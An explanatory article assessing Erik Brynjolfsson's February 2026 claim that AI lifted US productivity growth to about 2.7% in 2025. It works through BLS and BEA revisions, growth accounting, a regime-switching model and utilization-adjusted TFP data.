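# Is AI raising US productivity growth? Erik Brynjolfsson's February 2026 estimate and the evidence

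## What did Erik Brynjolfsson claim in February 2026?

On February 15, 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in a Financial Times op-ed, "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible", that artificial intelligence had begun to raise US productivity growth. Brynjolfsson directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University. Productivity is the amount an economy produces relative to what it puts in, and its growth is among the biggest influences on how fast living standards rise over decades. US productivity had grown slowly for much of the previous ten years. Companies were spending heavily on AI, and economists disagreed about when, or whether, that spending would show up in national statistics.

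A jobs report prompted the op-ed. On February 11 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts jobs and hours, cut its figure for the jobs that US employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, Jason Ma (2026) reported for Fortune in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Employers had added 1.46 million in 2024. The cut came from the annual benchmark revision, in which the BLS corrects its survey-based job counts against near-complete employer records.

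Brynjolfsson wrote that real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the country produces, had grown by 3.7% in the fourth quarter. That figure was a nowcast, a running estimate that forecasters make before the official figure comes out, so Ma described GDP as "tracking" 3.7%. It was also an annualized rate, meaning the growth the economy would have had over a year if it had kept up the quarter's pace.

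Brynjolfsson called this combination of high output and "significantly lower labour input" the hallmark of productivity growth. He estimated that US productivity grew roughly 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade. He wrote that the US was moving from an "investment phase", in which companies pay for a new technology and reorganize around it, to a "harvest phase", in which those efforts produce output that statisticians can measure.

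Mark Carrigan (2026), in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*, objected to the phrase "significantly lower labour input" as a horrible way to talk about people's jobs. The phrase is also a little misleading, because employers added 181,000 jobs in 2025, though that was 403,000 fewer than first reported. On a national payroll of about 159 million, 403,000 jobs is a quarter of one percent, so the revision alone could lift estimated productivity growth by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point. The rest of the 2.7% had to come from output, and Brynjolfsson had only a nowcast of output for the last quarter of the year.

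The "near doubling" compares productivity growth in 2025 with a ten-year average, not with 2024. Fortune's headline obscured this by describing productivity as "doubling in 2025". Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, the same rate that the Labor Department's figures showed for 2024 as of March 2025, according to Marketplace (2025).

### Measurement, inference and prediction

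Little of the op-ed is strictly measurement. The BLS counted the jobs, and forecasters supplied the 3.7%. Brynjolfsson combined such figures into an estimate for the whole year before the official productivity release. That estimate is the easiest part of the op-ed to check, since anyone can compare it with the official number.

Payroll and GDP data do not record who used AI or what they did with it, so Brynjolfsson inferred its role in the faster growth. He relied on the productivity J-curve, his theory that a major new technology first holds measured productivity down and later pushes it up. He supported this with evidence from below the national level, including his study with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

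He also said that, from what he had seen inside companies, most businesses still used AI for narrow jobs such as translating or summarizing. But he had found "a small cohort of power users" who handed entire workflows to AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own) and finished in hours what used to take weeks. This fits a little awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because a small cohort can move a national average only if its gains are enormous or if it produces much more of the country's output than "small" suggests. These power users are better evidence that large gains are possible than that the country was already getting them in 2025.

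Brynjolfsson also predicted that the faster growth would last, writing of a shift from "AI experimentation" to "structural utility" and of a "coming economic transformation". In a passage that Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* excerpted, he warned that productivity figures are "famously volatile" and that only several more periods of sustained growth could confirm a new trend. He added that geopolitical or monetary trouble could cancel the gains. These cautions are sensible, but they apply mainly to the prediction. Several more good years would establish that growth had sped up, but not that AI was the reason.

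### Labor productivity, its components and the Solow paradox

The 2.7% refers to labor productivity, which is real output divided by hours worked. RAND, the research institute, notes that economists and policymakers most often mean this measure when they talk about productivity, and that the most cited version is the quarterly BLS figure for the nonfarm business sector. That sector makes up about 76% of GDP and leaves out farms, government, nonprofits and households. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) points out that working longer hours does not in itself raise labor productivity, because hours increase along with output.

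For small changes, growth in labor productivity is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours. Economists then split it into three parts that add up to the total:

labor productivity growth = TFP growth + capital deepening + change in workforce skill

Capital deepening is an increase in capital, such as equipment and software, per hour worked. The skill term captures a more educated or more experienced workforce. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is whatever growth in output remains after accounting for labor and capital. Each input counts in proportion to the share of national income it earns, so with α for capital's share the identity reads:

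g(Y/H) = g(A) + α × g(K/H) + (1 − α) × g(q)

Here g is a growth rate, Y is real output, H is hours worked, K is capital, q is the average skill of an hour of work, and A is TFP.

In a hypothetical year, output grows by 2.8% and hours by 0.1%, so labor productivity grows by about 2.7%. Capital per hour grows by 3% and skill by 0.6%, and capital earns a third of income and labor two thirds. Capital deepening then contributes 1.0 percentage point (a third of 3) and skill 0.4 (two thirds of 0.6), which leaves 1.3 points for TFP growth. If capital per hour grew by 6% instead, labor productivity growth would still be about 2.7%, but capital deepening would contribute 2.0 points, leaving 0.3 for TFP growth.

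This is why an estimate like Brynjolfsson's cannot show what caused the growth. Comparing output with jobs gives an estimate of productivity growth, the left side of the identity, but not of the terms on the right. AI could raise any of those terms. A company that buys servers adds to capital per hour. Staff who get more done with the same equipment raise TFP. A company that stops hiring beginners raises the average experience of its workers. Each of these can also happen for reasons unrelated to AI. TFP is also hard to interpret because economists calculate it as a remainder, so it includes any mistakes in measuring output, hours, capital or skill.

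Robert Solow, the economist who developed this method of accounting in the 1950s, wrote in 1987 that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity ...", a line now often quoted in the debate about AI. American companies had by then spent large sums on information technology without any visible improvement in efficiency, and economists came to call this the Solow paradox or the productivity paradox. Fortune (2026) dates it from the 1970s to the 1990s and notes that productivity growth did pick up, well after the computers arrived.

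People on both sides of the AI question now quote Solow, because early statistics look the same whether a technology will raise productivity in ten years or never raise it much. Brynjolfsson argued in his op-ed that the gains from AI had begun to appear in the data.

### Brynjolfsson's record and his interests

He has worked on this problem for most of his career. According to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab biography, he was among the first researchers to measure what information technology contributed to productivity, and to study the "organizational capital" that goes with it, the practices and know-how a company builds up around its machines. He wrote *The Second Machine Age* with Andrew McAfee of MIT, and he developed the J-curve with the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

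He also has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, an economist known for his pessimism about modern innovation. Brynjolfsson wagered some years ago that US nonfarm business productivity would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon doubted this because growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so the rate would have to rise by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that he thought of it as "more of a reputational bet". Few forecasts in this field include both a number and a deadline, as this one does. However, the bet does not test whether AI is responsible, since Brynjolfsson wins if productivity grows fast enough for any reason.

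His financial interest is in Workhelix, which he co-founded in 2022 with McAfee, Rock and James Milin, its chief executive. The short biographies on Brynjolfsson's website describe it as helping companies "identify opportunities for generative AI", and *Workhelix*, a page by AI Fund, one of its investors, lists him as co-chairman. According to TechCrunch's *Workhelix taps years of research to help enterprises*, the company breaks a client's jobs down into tasks, scores each task for how well AI could speed it up, and then tracks whether the AI the client adopts is working. Its customers have included Accenture, Wayfair and Coursera, and it raised $15 million in its first large funding round. Brynjolfsson told TechCrunch, "I think there's a trillion-dollar opportunity here to create value."

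A company like Workhelix does better when executives believe AI is a good investment. This doesn't affect the payroll revision or GDP, which government statisticians produce and outsiders can look up. It matters more where readers depend on Brynjolfsson's judgment and on what he happens to see. A researcher who advises companies on adopting AI will meet many that are keen to adopt it, and power users are probably easier to find among them than in the economy at large. However, he published the J-curve paper in 2021, before Workhelix or ChatGPT existed, so he did not invent the theory to suit the product. His interests are hardly a reason to doubt the arithmetic, but they are a reason to want independent evidence on the cause of the productivity growth.

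### First reactions

The best-known objection came out on February 14, a day before the op-ed. In a short note, *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, reworked Solow's line to say that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." He saw no trace of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins or expected earnings of the S&P 493, the large listed US companies other than the seven technology giants. He wrote that a J-curve might or might not be at work. He added that fierce competition among the makers of language models was pushing the price to users toward zero, so the economic value would have to come from what other industries did with the models.

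Slok wrote three days after the BLS revision, so he and Brynjolfsson were looking at much the same national data, but they disagreed about what would count as a sign of AI. Slok's point about profits is the weaker one, since companies that become more efficient may have to pass the savings on to customers, leaving margins unchanged. His point about productivity data is harder to answer, because one good year has many possible explanations.

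Others were more receptive. In *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen granted that caution was fine but added that the figures "hardly push the other way". Earlier in February, Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics had concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth", because output in the information and communication industries had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. He attributed earlier job cuts in those industries to overhiring during the pandemic, but noted that the cuts had continued through the boom. However, these industries build and sell AI, and booming demand for their products doesn't show that users such as insurers or hospitals are getting more done with them.

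McAfee endorsed the op-ed on his Substack, geekway, in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, and admitted that he should have put "probably" in the title. His post includes a comment from Rock, who also expected Brynjolfsson to win the bet but thought the AI now visible in the statistics was the machine learning of the 2010s, software that predicts and classifies. He told McAfee that generative AI was still too new to show up in economy-wide data. If Rock is right, the productivity gains of 2025 came largely from tools that companies had adopted before ChatGPT, and are a poor guide to what chatbots and agents had done so far.

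Critics questioned whether AI explained the growth in output. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* noted his role at Workhelix and argued that the GDP growth he cited might reflect heavy spending on AI infrastructure, with little gain yet from using AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* made the fullest early case against a boom. By then the government's first estimate had put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 1.4%, below the nowcast of 3.7%, partly because of a government shutdown. The magazine put productivity growth for 2025 at about 1.9%. It also found that output had outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. Because gaps that large have often opened without AI, this counts against treating the "decoupling" of 2025 as a sign of AI's effect.

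Mary Daly, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, took a middle position in *The AI Moment?* (2026). She told a Silicon Valley audience on February 17 that AI's effect on productivity growth remained uncertain and that policymakers would have to look for early signs in both the data and businesses.

Within weeks, some skeptics had moved toward Brynjolfsson's view. The economist Alex Imas had first written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains researchers found in individual tasks and jobs were not yet visible in national figures. In March he changed his assessment, citing newly revised data, and reported that Jason Furman of Harvard, another skeptic, had done the same. Imas added that the question was not settled.

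In a later McKinsey interview, *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, Brynjolfsson sounded more measured. He described "early signs" in the national statistics and large effects at particular companies. He conceded that the change was "not widespread across the economy yet", but was sure it would be in time. In June his lab began publishing free, regularly updated indicators of AI's effects on jobs, growth and technology adoption (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

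## How fast did US productivity grow in 2025, and was 2.7% right?

The official estimate of US labor productivity growth for 2025 is now 2.3%, below Brynjolfsson's 2.7%. The 2.3% figure compares average productivity in 2025 with the average in 2024. The estimate for growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 is 2.4%. Both official estimates come from the November 5 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and both differ from what the agency first published in March.

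### How the BLS calculates the figure

The BLS calculates productivity from an index of real output and an index of hours worked, which it builds from data that government agencies already collect. For output, it starts with GDP, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles, and removes everything outside the nonfarm business sector. For hours, it starts with the monthly payroll survey, in which employers report how many jobs they have and how many hours they pay for. It then subtracts paid time off, adds off-the-clock work, and adds the hours of self-employed and unpaid family workers, which it estimates from a household survey.

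In these indexes, 2017 equals 100:

| Nonfarm business sector | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 121.9 | 125.2 | 2.7% |
| Hours worked | 105.3 | 105.7 | 0.4% |
| Output per hour | 115.8 | 118.4 | 2.3% |

Dividing the 2025 output index (125.2) by the hours index (105.7) and multiplying by 100 gives a productivity index of 118.4. Dividing that by the 2024 index of 115.8 gives growth of 2.2%, which may differ from the BLS's figure because the BLS publishes its indexes to one decimal place but calculates growth from three. Output grew by 2.7% in 2025, coincidentally the same as the 2.7% estimate for productivity growth. Productivity would have grown by 2.7% only if people had worked no more hours than in 2024.

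The February payroll revision mattered because fewer hours with the same output means higher output per hour. On March 5 the BLS incorporated the revision into its productivity data, lowering hours in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and leaving output unchanged. In the January edition of *Productivity and Costs*, productivity in the third quarter of 2025 was 1.9% higher than a year earlier. By late March the same figure was 2.4%, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data page from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Brynjolfsson was right that removing jobs from the payroll count would raise measured productivity.

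The revision to the job count raised measured productivity growth by more than the 403,000 jobs in the headlines suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the jobs report of February 11, cut the count for December 2025 by 1,029,000 and the count for December 2024 by about 626,000. The revision therefore lowered job growth from one December to the next by 403,000, or a quarter of one percent of payroll employment. It lowered growth between the annual averages by more, because the overcount began partway through 2024 but averaged nearly a million jobs across 2025. If the overcount grew steadily from April 2024, the revision took about 0.4 percentage points off employment growth between the two years.

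Job counts are still a poor substitute for hours, because people in the same number of jobs can work more or less. The average workweek in private companies rose 0.6%, from 34.1 hours in January 2025 to 34.3 hours a year later, while the number of jobs grew by about 0.1% during 2025. Single months are noisy, and the BLS rounds the workweek to a tenth of an hour. But even a tenth of an hour is 0.3% of the week, slightly more labor than the 403,000 jobs represent. An analyst who looked only at payrolls would have missed most of the growth in hours and overestimated productivity growth.

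The payroll total also includes government employees, whose hours are not counted in nonfarm business productivity. Federal employment fell by 327,000 between October 2024 and January 2026, according to the jobs report, which made national hiring look weaker. The "significantly lower labour input" in the op-ed was therefore partly due to a shrinking federal workforce, which has no direct effect on business productivity.

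### The fourth-quarter GDP miss

The other half of Brynjolfsson's argument was output growth, which he put at 3.7% for the fourth quarter. His figure matches the estimate from GDPNow, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's forecasting model. That estimate fell from 4.2% on February 2 to 3.7% on February 10, according to the bank's text in Climateer Investing's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Estimate For Q4 GDP Growth Now Down To 3.7%* (2026).

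Other forecasts were lower. The Capital Spectator's *US Growth Expected To Moderate In Next Week's Q4 GDP Report* gave a median of 2.7% for the nowcasts it tracked and called GDPNow the "upside outlier". investingLive (2026) reported that by the eve of the official release GDPNow had fallen to 3.0%, which was also the average forecast in a Reuters survey of economists. On February 20, five days after the op-ed, the BEA published its first estimate, 1.4%. Nearly all forecasters had been too optimistic, but Brynjolfsson had relied on one of the highest forecasts available.

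The government shutdown explains part of the gap. Agencies furloughed some employees from October 1 to November 12, and the services they would have provided were missing from GDP. Their back pay did not restore the lost output, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) treated it as a temporary rise in the price of federal labor. The BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) put the loss at about 1.0 percentage point of fourth-quarter growth. Adding that back gives 2.4%, still short of 3.7%, so the missing federal work explains less than half of the gap. The BEA could not isolate the shutdown's other effects, such as any business that private companies lost.

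The furloughs reduced the productivity figure much less than GDP because the productivity figure excludes general government. The BLS's first fourth-quarter productivity estimate, released on March 5, put growth in nonfarm business output at 2.6%, compared with GDP growth of 1.4%. Hours fell by 0.2%, so productivity rose at an annualized rate of 2.8%. This was much better for Brynjolfsson's estimate than the GDP report alone would have suggested.

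On March 13 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) cut its estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth again, to 0.7%. Its *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) attributed the cut to lower estimates of exports, consumer spending, government spending and investment, including reductions for health care and software based on new data. The estimate of the shutdown's direct effect was still about 1.0 point, so the shutdown did not account for this second cut. In *Productivity Growth* (2026), Moran, a former chief economist at Daiwa Capital Markets America, noted that the BLS then reduced its estimate of business output growth from 2.6% to 1.5% without changing hours. That lowered estimated fourth-quarter productivity growth from 2.8% to 1.8%. The estimate was 1.6% by June and is now 1.2%.

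### Which measure did Brynjolfsson mean?

In the passage Carrigan quotes, Brynjolfsson wrote of "a US productivity increase of roughly 2.7 per cent for 2025". That could mean annual average growth, which is the usual meaning of growth "for" a year, and he did compare it with an "annual average" for the decade. But his evidence, a GDP figure for the last quarter and a job count running from December to December, fits fourth-quarter growth better. The official estimates of both have moved as follows:

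| Date of BLS release | Annual average growth, 2025 | Fourth-quarter growth, 2025 | Fourth quarter alone, annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 5, 2026 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| March 24, 2026 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| November 5, 2026 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The March 5 edition of *Productivity and Costs* contained the first official figures for 2025, and Mutikani (2026) reported the lower March 24 figures for Reuters.

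If Brynjolfsson meant annual average growth, his 2.7% estimate was 0.5 points above the first official figure and is 0.4 points above the current one. If he meant fourth-quarter growth, he was very close. The first official figure was a little higher than his estimate, and the current one is 0.3 points lower. That is respectable for an estimate made three weeks before any official number existed, but it was also somewhat lucky, since he had used a GDP figure more than twice as high as the real one.

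Annual average productivity growth would have been below 2.7% even if the nowcast had been correct. If GDP had grown by 3.7% in the fourth quarter, with all of the extra output coming from businesses and no change in hours, the BLS data of March 5 imply annual average growth of about 2.4%, because the strong fourth quarter is averaged with the other three. Fourth-quarter growth would have been about 3.5%. Brynjolfsson's 2.7% falls between the two, so he may have used a different measure of output or labor.

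The last quarter affects the two official measures differently because one compares fourth quarters and the other compares averages for whole years. Cutting the fourth quarter's annualized growth rate by one percentage point lowers productivity in that quarter by about a quarter of one percent. Growth from fourth quarter to fourth quarter then falls by about a quarter of a point, while growth in the annual average falls by only about a sixteenth of a point. This is roughly what happened between March 5 and March 24.

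Annual average growth also includes some of the previous year's growth. In the last quarter of 2024, the productivity index was 117.0, about 1% above that year's average of 115.8. If productivity had stayed at that level throughout 2025, annual average growth would still have been about 1%, more than two fifths of the official 2.3%. Growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 excludes this carryover, so it is a better measure of what changed during 2025.

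### Productivity grew faster in 2024

The BLS now estimates that annual average productivity growth was 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. On this measure, productivity growth slowed by about 0.9 percentage points in 2025. Output growth fell from 3.2% to 2.7%, while growth in hours worked rose from zero to 0.4%.

When Brynjolfsson wrote, the official figure for 2024 was 2.8%, slightly above his estimate for 2025. The BLS raised the 2024 figure to 3.0% in March because the payroll revision he had cited as evidence about 2025 also lowered hours for 2024. It raised the figure again in November, to 3.2%, after the BEA revised its output data.

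Fourth-quarter growth supported Brynjolfsson for a while. The late March figures showed a slight acceleration, from 2.3% in 2024 to 2.5% in 2025, but the November revisions changed that to a slight slowdown, from 2.6% to 2.4%. Differences this small are probably weak evidence either way. Still, neither measure now supports the idea that productivity growth took off in 2025.

### Did the growth rate nearly double?

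Brynjolfsson's "near doubling" compares his 2.7% estimate for 2025 with a ten-year average of 1.4%, so it depends as much on the average as on the estimate. The official 2025 figure of 2.3% is about 1.6 times that average. Other baselines give quite different ratios.

The BLS compares business cycles, so that booms and recessions partly cancel out. Productivity grew by 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, a period that includes the financial crisis and the slow recovery. Growth in 2025 was about one and a half times that. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses 2013 to 2019, when productivity grew by about 1.3% a year. Of these baselines, this one makes 2025 look strongest, and even the official figure for 2025 is about 1.8 times as high.

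Since 1947, however, productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year. By that standard 2025 was an ordinary year, and even Brynjolfsson's 2.7% would have been good but not remarkable. Over this longer period, the rise from the 2010s looks more like a return to normal than a take-off. It will take more than one year's data to tell whether the faster growth will last.

A recent ten-year average also includes 2022, an unusual year in which productivity fell by 1.5% because hours rose by about 4% while output rose by only 2.5%. Excluding one year of −1.5% growth would raise a ten-year average of 1.4% to 1.7%.

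The 1.4% also does not seem to match the BLS series. The index rose from 100 in 2017 to 115.8 in 2024, so productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over those seven years, even with 2022 included. For the ten years to 2024 to average only 1.4%, productivity would have had to shrink between 2014 and 2017, which is hard to reconcile with steady growth of around 1.3% or 1.5% in that period. If it grew by 1.5% a year from 2014 to 2017, the ten-year average is about 1.9%, and growth in 2025 was only about 1.2 times that.

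Brynjolfsson may have taken his 1.4% from a broader measure, such as GDP per worker, or from an earlier ten-year period. Either could be reasonable, but comparing the two numbers means little if he did not calculate them in the same way. The official measure supports the claim that growth nearly doubled only in comparison with the weak years before the pandemic, and even then not very well.

### How far revisions can move the numbers

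The BLS also publishes productivity for nonfinancial corporations, a narrower group that produces about half of GDP. It excludes banks, insurers and unincorporated businesses. The BLS measures the group's output by adding up the costs and incomes that production generates, rather than by starting with GDP and removing sectors.

Until November, the corporate figures supported Brynjolfsson's 2.7% estimate better than the headline figures did, showing productivity growth of 2.9% in 2025. Then the BEA released its yearly update of the national accounts, and the BLS cut corporate output growth for 2025 from 3.1% to 2.3%. The BLS did not revise hours, so corporate productivity growth fell to 2.1%. This 0.8-point revision was twice as large as the gap between Brynjolfsson's estimate and the official 2.3%. The same update raised growth for the nonfarm business sector by 0.2 points.

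The corporate figure for 2024 has been revised even more. The BLS cut it from 4.3% to 2.6% in January 2026, and it is now 2.4% after further revisions. These changes removed nearly half of the growth that an AI explanation based on the 4.3% figure would have had to account for. Full-year nonfarm business figures have been steadier, and the 2025 figure has so far stayed between 2.1% and 2.3%. An annual average of 2.7% therefore looks unlikely, though later updates could still change the figure.

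### The path since 2025

Quarterly growth has been much less steady. All but the last column below are annualized rates, as the BLS published them in November:

| Quarter | Output | Hours | Productivity | Productivity, change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | −0.1% | 0.0% | −0.1% | 2.3% |
| 2025 Q2 | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 2025 Q3 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 2025 Q4 | 1.0% | −0.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
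| 2026 Q1 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 2026 Q2 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 2026 Q3 | 3.7% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Nearly all of the growth during 2025 came in the two middle quarters. Quarterly productivity growth has risen throughout 2026, reaching an annualized 3.6% in the third quarter. But year-over-year growth has fallen since the first quarter, to 2.1%, because the comparison no longer includes the fast quarters of mid-2025. People can therefore cite the same table to argue that productivity growth is speeding up or slowing down.

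Moran advises against putting much weight on any one quarter and finds that even four-quarter averages jump around. Quarterly estimates are also revised. The BLS initially put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%, lowered it to 0.3% in the June edition of *Productivity and Costs*, and now puts it at 1.4%.

The third-quarter figure will change too, when the BLS publishes its revision on December 8, 2026. The BLS calculated the current 3.6% from data behind the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which put GDP growth at 3.4%. On November 25, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that to 4.3%. If much of the extra output came from businesses and hours stay about the same, productivity growth will rise too.

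## Has productivity growth moved to a higher trend?

Productivity growth may have moved to a higher trend, but the evidence is still weak. US labor productivity has grown about one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than it did from 2005 to 2022. In May 2026, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated a 57% probability that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth. When they applied the same method to total factor productivity (TFP), which leaves out the gains from extra equipment, the probability was 21%.

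### Why one year is not enough

A trend is the rate around which growth fluctuates, and productivity growth fluctuates a lot. Productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022 and rose by 3.2% in 2024, but technology is very unlikely to have got worse in 2022 and then improved sharply in 2024.

One year of growth is weak evidence of a change in trend. Suppose the slow trend is 1.5% a year and the fast trend is 3%, and that growth varies around either trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A year of 3% growth would be only about 1.6 times as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one. Someone who initially thought the two trends equally likely should put the probability of the fast trend at 62% after that year. Four such years in a row would raise it to 88%. The official 2.3% for 2025 would barely move it from 50%, because 2.3% is about halfway between the two trends.

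John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told a conference in Iceland in May that "real-time identification of structural change is extraordinarily difficult", according to Reuters' *Fed’s Williams* (2026). He added that people adjust their expectations of growth slowly, so the economy at first behaves as if a permanent improvement were temporary. If so, the behavior of consumers and investors is also weak early evidence of whether trend growth has risen.

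Some economists have been quicker to see a change. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, announced a revival in US productivity growth, citing growth of 2.9% over the year to the first quarter. Two quarters later, the year-over-year rate had fallen to 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

### A model with two growth states

The economists Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a regime-switching model in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026). The model assumes that the economy is always in one of two states, high growth or low growth. Nobody can observe the state directly, so they estimated its probability from the growth figures.

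The simplest model of this kind uses decades of data to estimate the average growth rate in each state and how far quarterly growth tends to stray from that average. It also estimates the chance that the economy moves from one state to the other in any given quarter. That chance is small because the states last for years. Growth stayed high through the late 1990s, for example, and low through the 2010s.

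The model then works through the quarters one at a time. It takes the previous quarter's probability of being in the high state and adjusts it for the chance of a switch. When the new growth figure, g, arrives, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(high, given g) = P(high) × f(g | high) ÷ [P(high) × f(g | high) + P(low) × f(g | low)]

Here f(g | high) is how likely growth of g would be in the high state, and f(g | low) is how likely it would be in the low state.

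This example uses the same hypothetical trends of 1.5% and 3%, with a standard deviation of 3 points because annualized quarterly rates are noisier than yearly ones. Suppose the probability that productivity is on the higher trend starts at 30%, and the chance of a switch in either direction is 3% a quarter. Allowing for a switch raises the probability to 31%. If productivity then grows at an annualized 4.5%, as it did in the third quarter of 2025, the probability rises to 40%. If growth falls to 1.2% in the following quarter, as it did, the probability drops to 36%. Even a quarter of very high growth changes the estimate only a little.

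Abdelrahman and Foerster estimated a 57% probability that the economy was in a high-growth state in the fourth quarter of 2025 based on labor productivity, and a 21% probability based on TFP. They concluded that neither figure was high enough to show that the economy had definitely entered that state.

The model also has only two states, so it has no category for a moderate improvement. Labor productivity has lately grown faster than in the 2010s but more slowly than in the late 1990s. The 57% probability could therefore mean either that it is unclear whether a boom has begun or that growth has settled somewhere in between.

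The estimate for the latest quarter is also the least certain because, unlike the estimates for earlier quarters, it can't use data from later ones. The slower growth of 2026 would probably lower the 57% figure, while the upward revision to 2024 growth would tend to raise it.

### What the model would have shown in 1997

With hindsight, the model easily identifies the boom of the late 1990s from either measure. To see how the boom would have looked at the time, Abdelrahman and Foerster reran the model on data ending in 1997. Both probabilities rose during 1996 and 1997, but neither came close to certainty, and the one based on labor productivity was higher than the one based on TFP. Labor productivity had begun to grow faster than TFP around the middle of 1996, much as it has in recent years.

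The economists saw this as reason for "cautious optimism". They noted that their rerun makes the picture in 1997 look clearer than it was, because they used today's revised data, while forecasters at the time had only preliminary figures.

The comparison shows that a reading of 57% and 21% is compatible with the early stage of a boom, but it is weaker evidence of how often such a reading precedes one. To estimate that, the economists would need to rerun the model at the start of several other upswings, including those that faded. Examples include the jumps in productivity growth that CSIS points to after the 2001 recession and the 2009 financial crisis, when companies cut hours faster than output fell.

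CSIS argues that the present resembles 2009 more than the 1990s. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its norm of 3%, and productivity growth rose too. Since 2022, output has grown at roughly its earlier pace, and productivity growth has risen because hours have not kept up with output. CSIS also rejects a comparison with the quiet years before the 1990s boom, since hours were still rising between 1987 and 1995 and "today hours are falling". That last claim is too strong, because the official index of hours was flat in 2024 and rose by 0.4% in 2025. But hours have barely grown, and this contrast with the earlier period weakens the analogy behind the cautious optimism. Productivity growth could still have moved to a higher trend, because output cannot accelerate as it did in the 1990s when the supply of labor is hardly growing, however productive workers become.

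### Why labor productivity has outpaced TFP

Under the growth identity, any labor productivity growth beyond TFP growth comes from capital deepening or rising workforce skill. Abdelrahman and Foerster attribute the recent gap to capital, noting that it coincided with a surge of investment in AI and data centers. On their reading, workers have better tools, but the economy has not yet become much better at producing output from the same tools and workers.

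The distinction matters for the trend because capital deepening raises productivity growth only while capital per hour keeps growing quickly. RAND warns that a temporary investment surge, without an improvement in innovation, could be a misleading sign of the economy's long-run path.

Capital per hour depends on hours as well as investment, however. CSIS calculates that labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, and that growth in capital input also fell. If capital earns a third of income, a 1.3-point slowdown in hours adds about 0.4 points a year to labor productivity growth through capital deepening, even if companies invest no more than before, because the same capital is spread over fewer hours than it otherwise would be. Some of the divergence that looks like an AI investment boom may therefore come from slow growth in hours.

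### Correcting for how hard people and machines work

TFP can rise without new technology. If a factory runs its machines for an extra night shift, or its staff work harder during the same paid hours, output rises more than recorded inputs do, and the difference is counted as TFP growth. The San Francisco Fed therefore publishes a version of TFP that corrects for utilization, meaning how hard people work and how many hours a week capital is in use.

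John Fernald, who built the series, adapted a method that he had developed with Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball. Nobody records effort directly, so the method estimates it largely from changes in hours per worker. The reasoning is that a company in need of more output will usually lengthen the workweek and demand more effort at the same time. The last step is a subtraction:

utilization-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization

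In the first quarter of 2026, for instance, TFP grew at an annualized rate of 0.18% and utilization at 2.32%, so utilization-adjusted TFP fell at a rate of about 2.1%.

CSIS reported that adjusted TFP had grown by just 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, when labor productivity grew by about 2.5%. The August 10 update, in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), was weaker still. It showed a fall of 0.42% over the four quarters to the second quarter. Averaging its quarterly rates splits the growth in labor productivity as follows:

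| Business sector, four quarters to 2026 Q2 | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
| Higher utilization | 1.5 |
| Capital deepening and skill | 0.9 |
| **Labor productivity growth** | **2.0** |

Taken at face value, the table shows that nearly three quarters of the year's productivity growth came from working people and machines harder, which cannot continue indefinitely. Capital deepening and skill accounted for the rest, and underlying efficiency declined.

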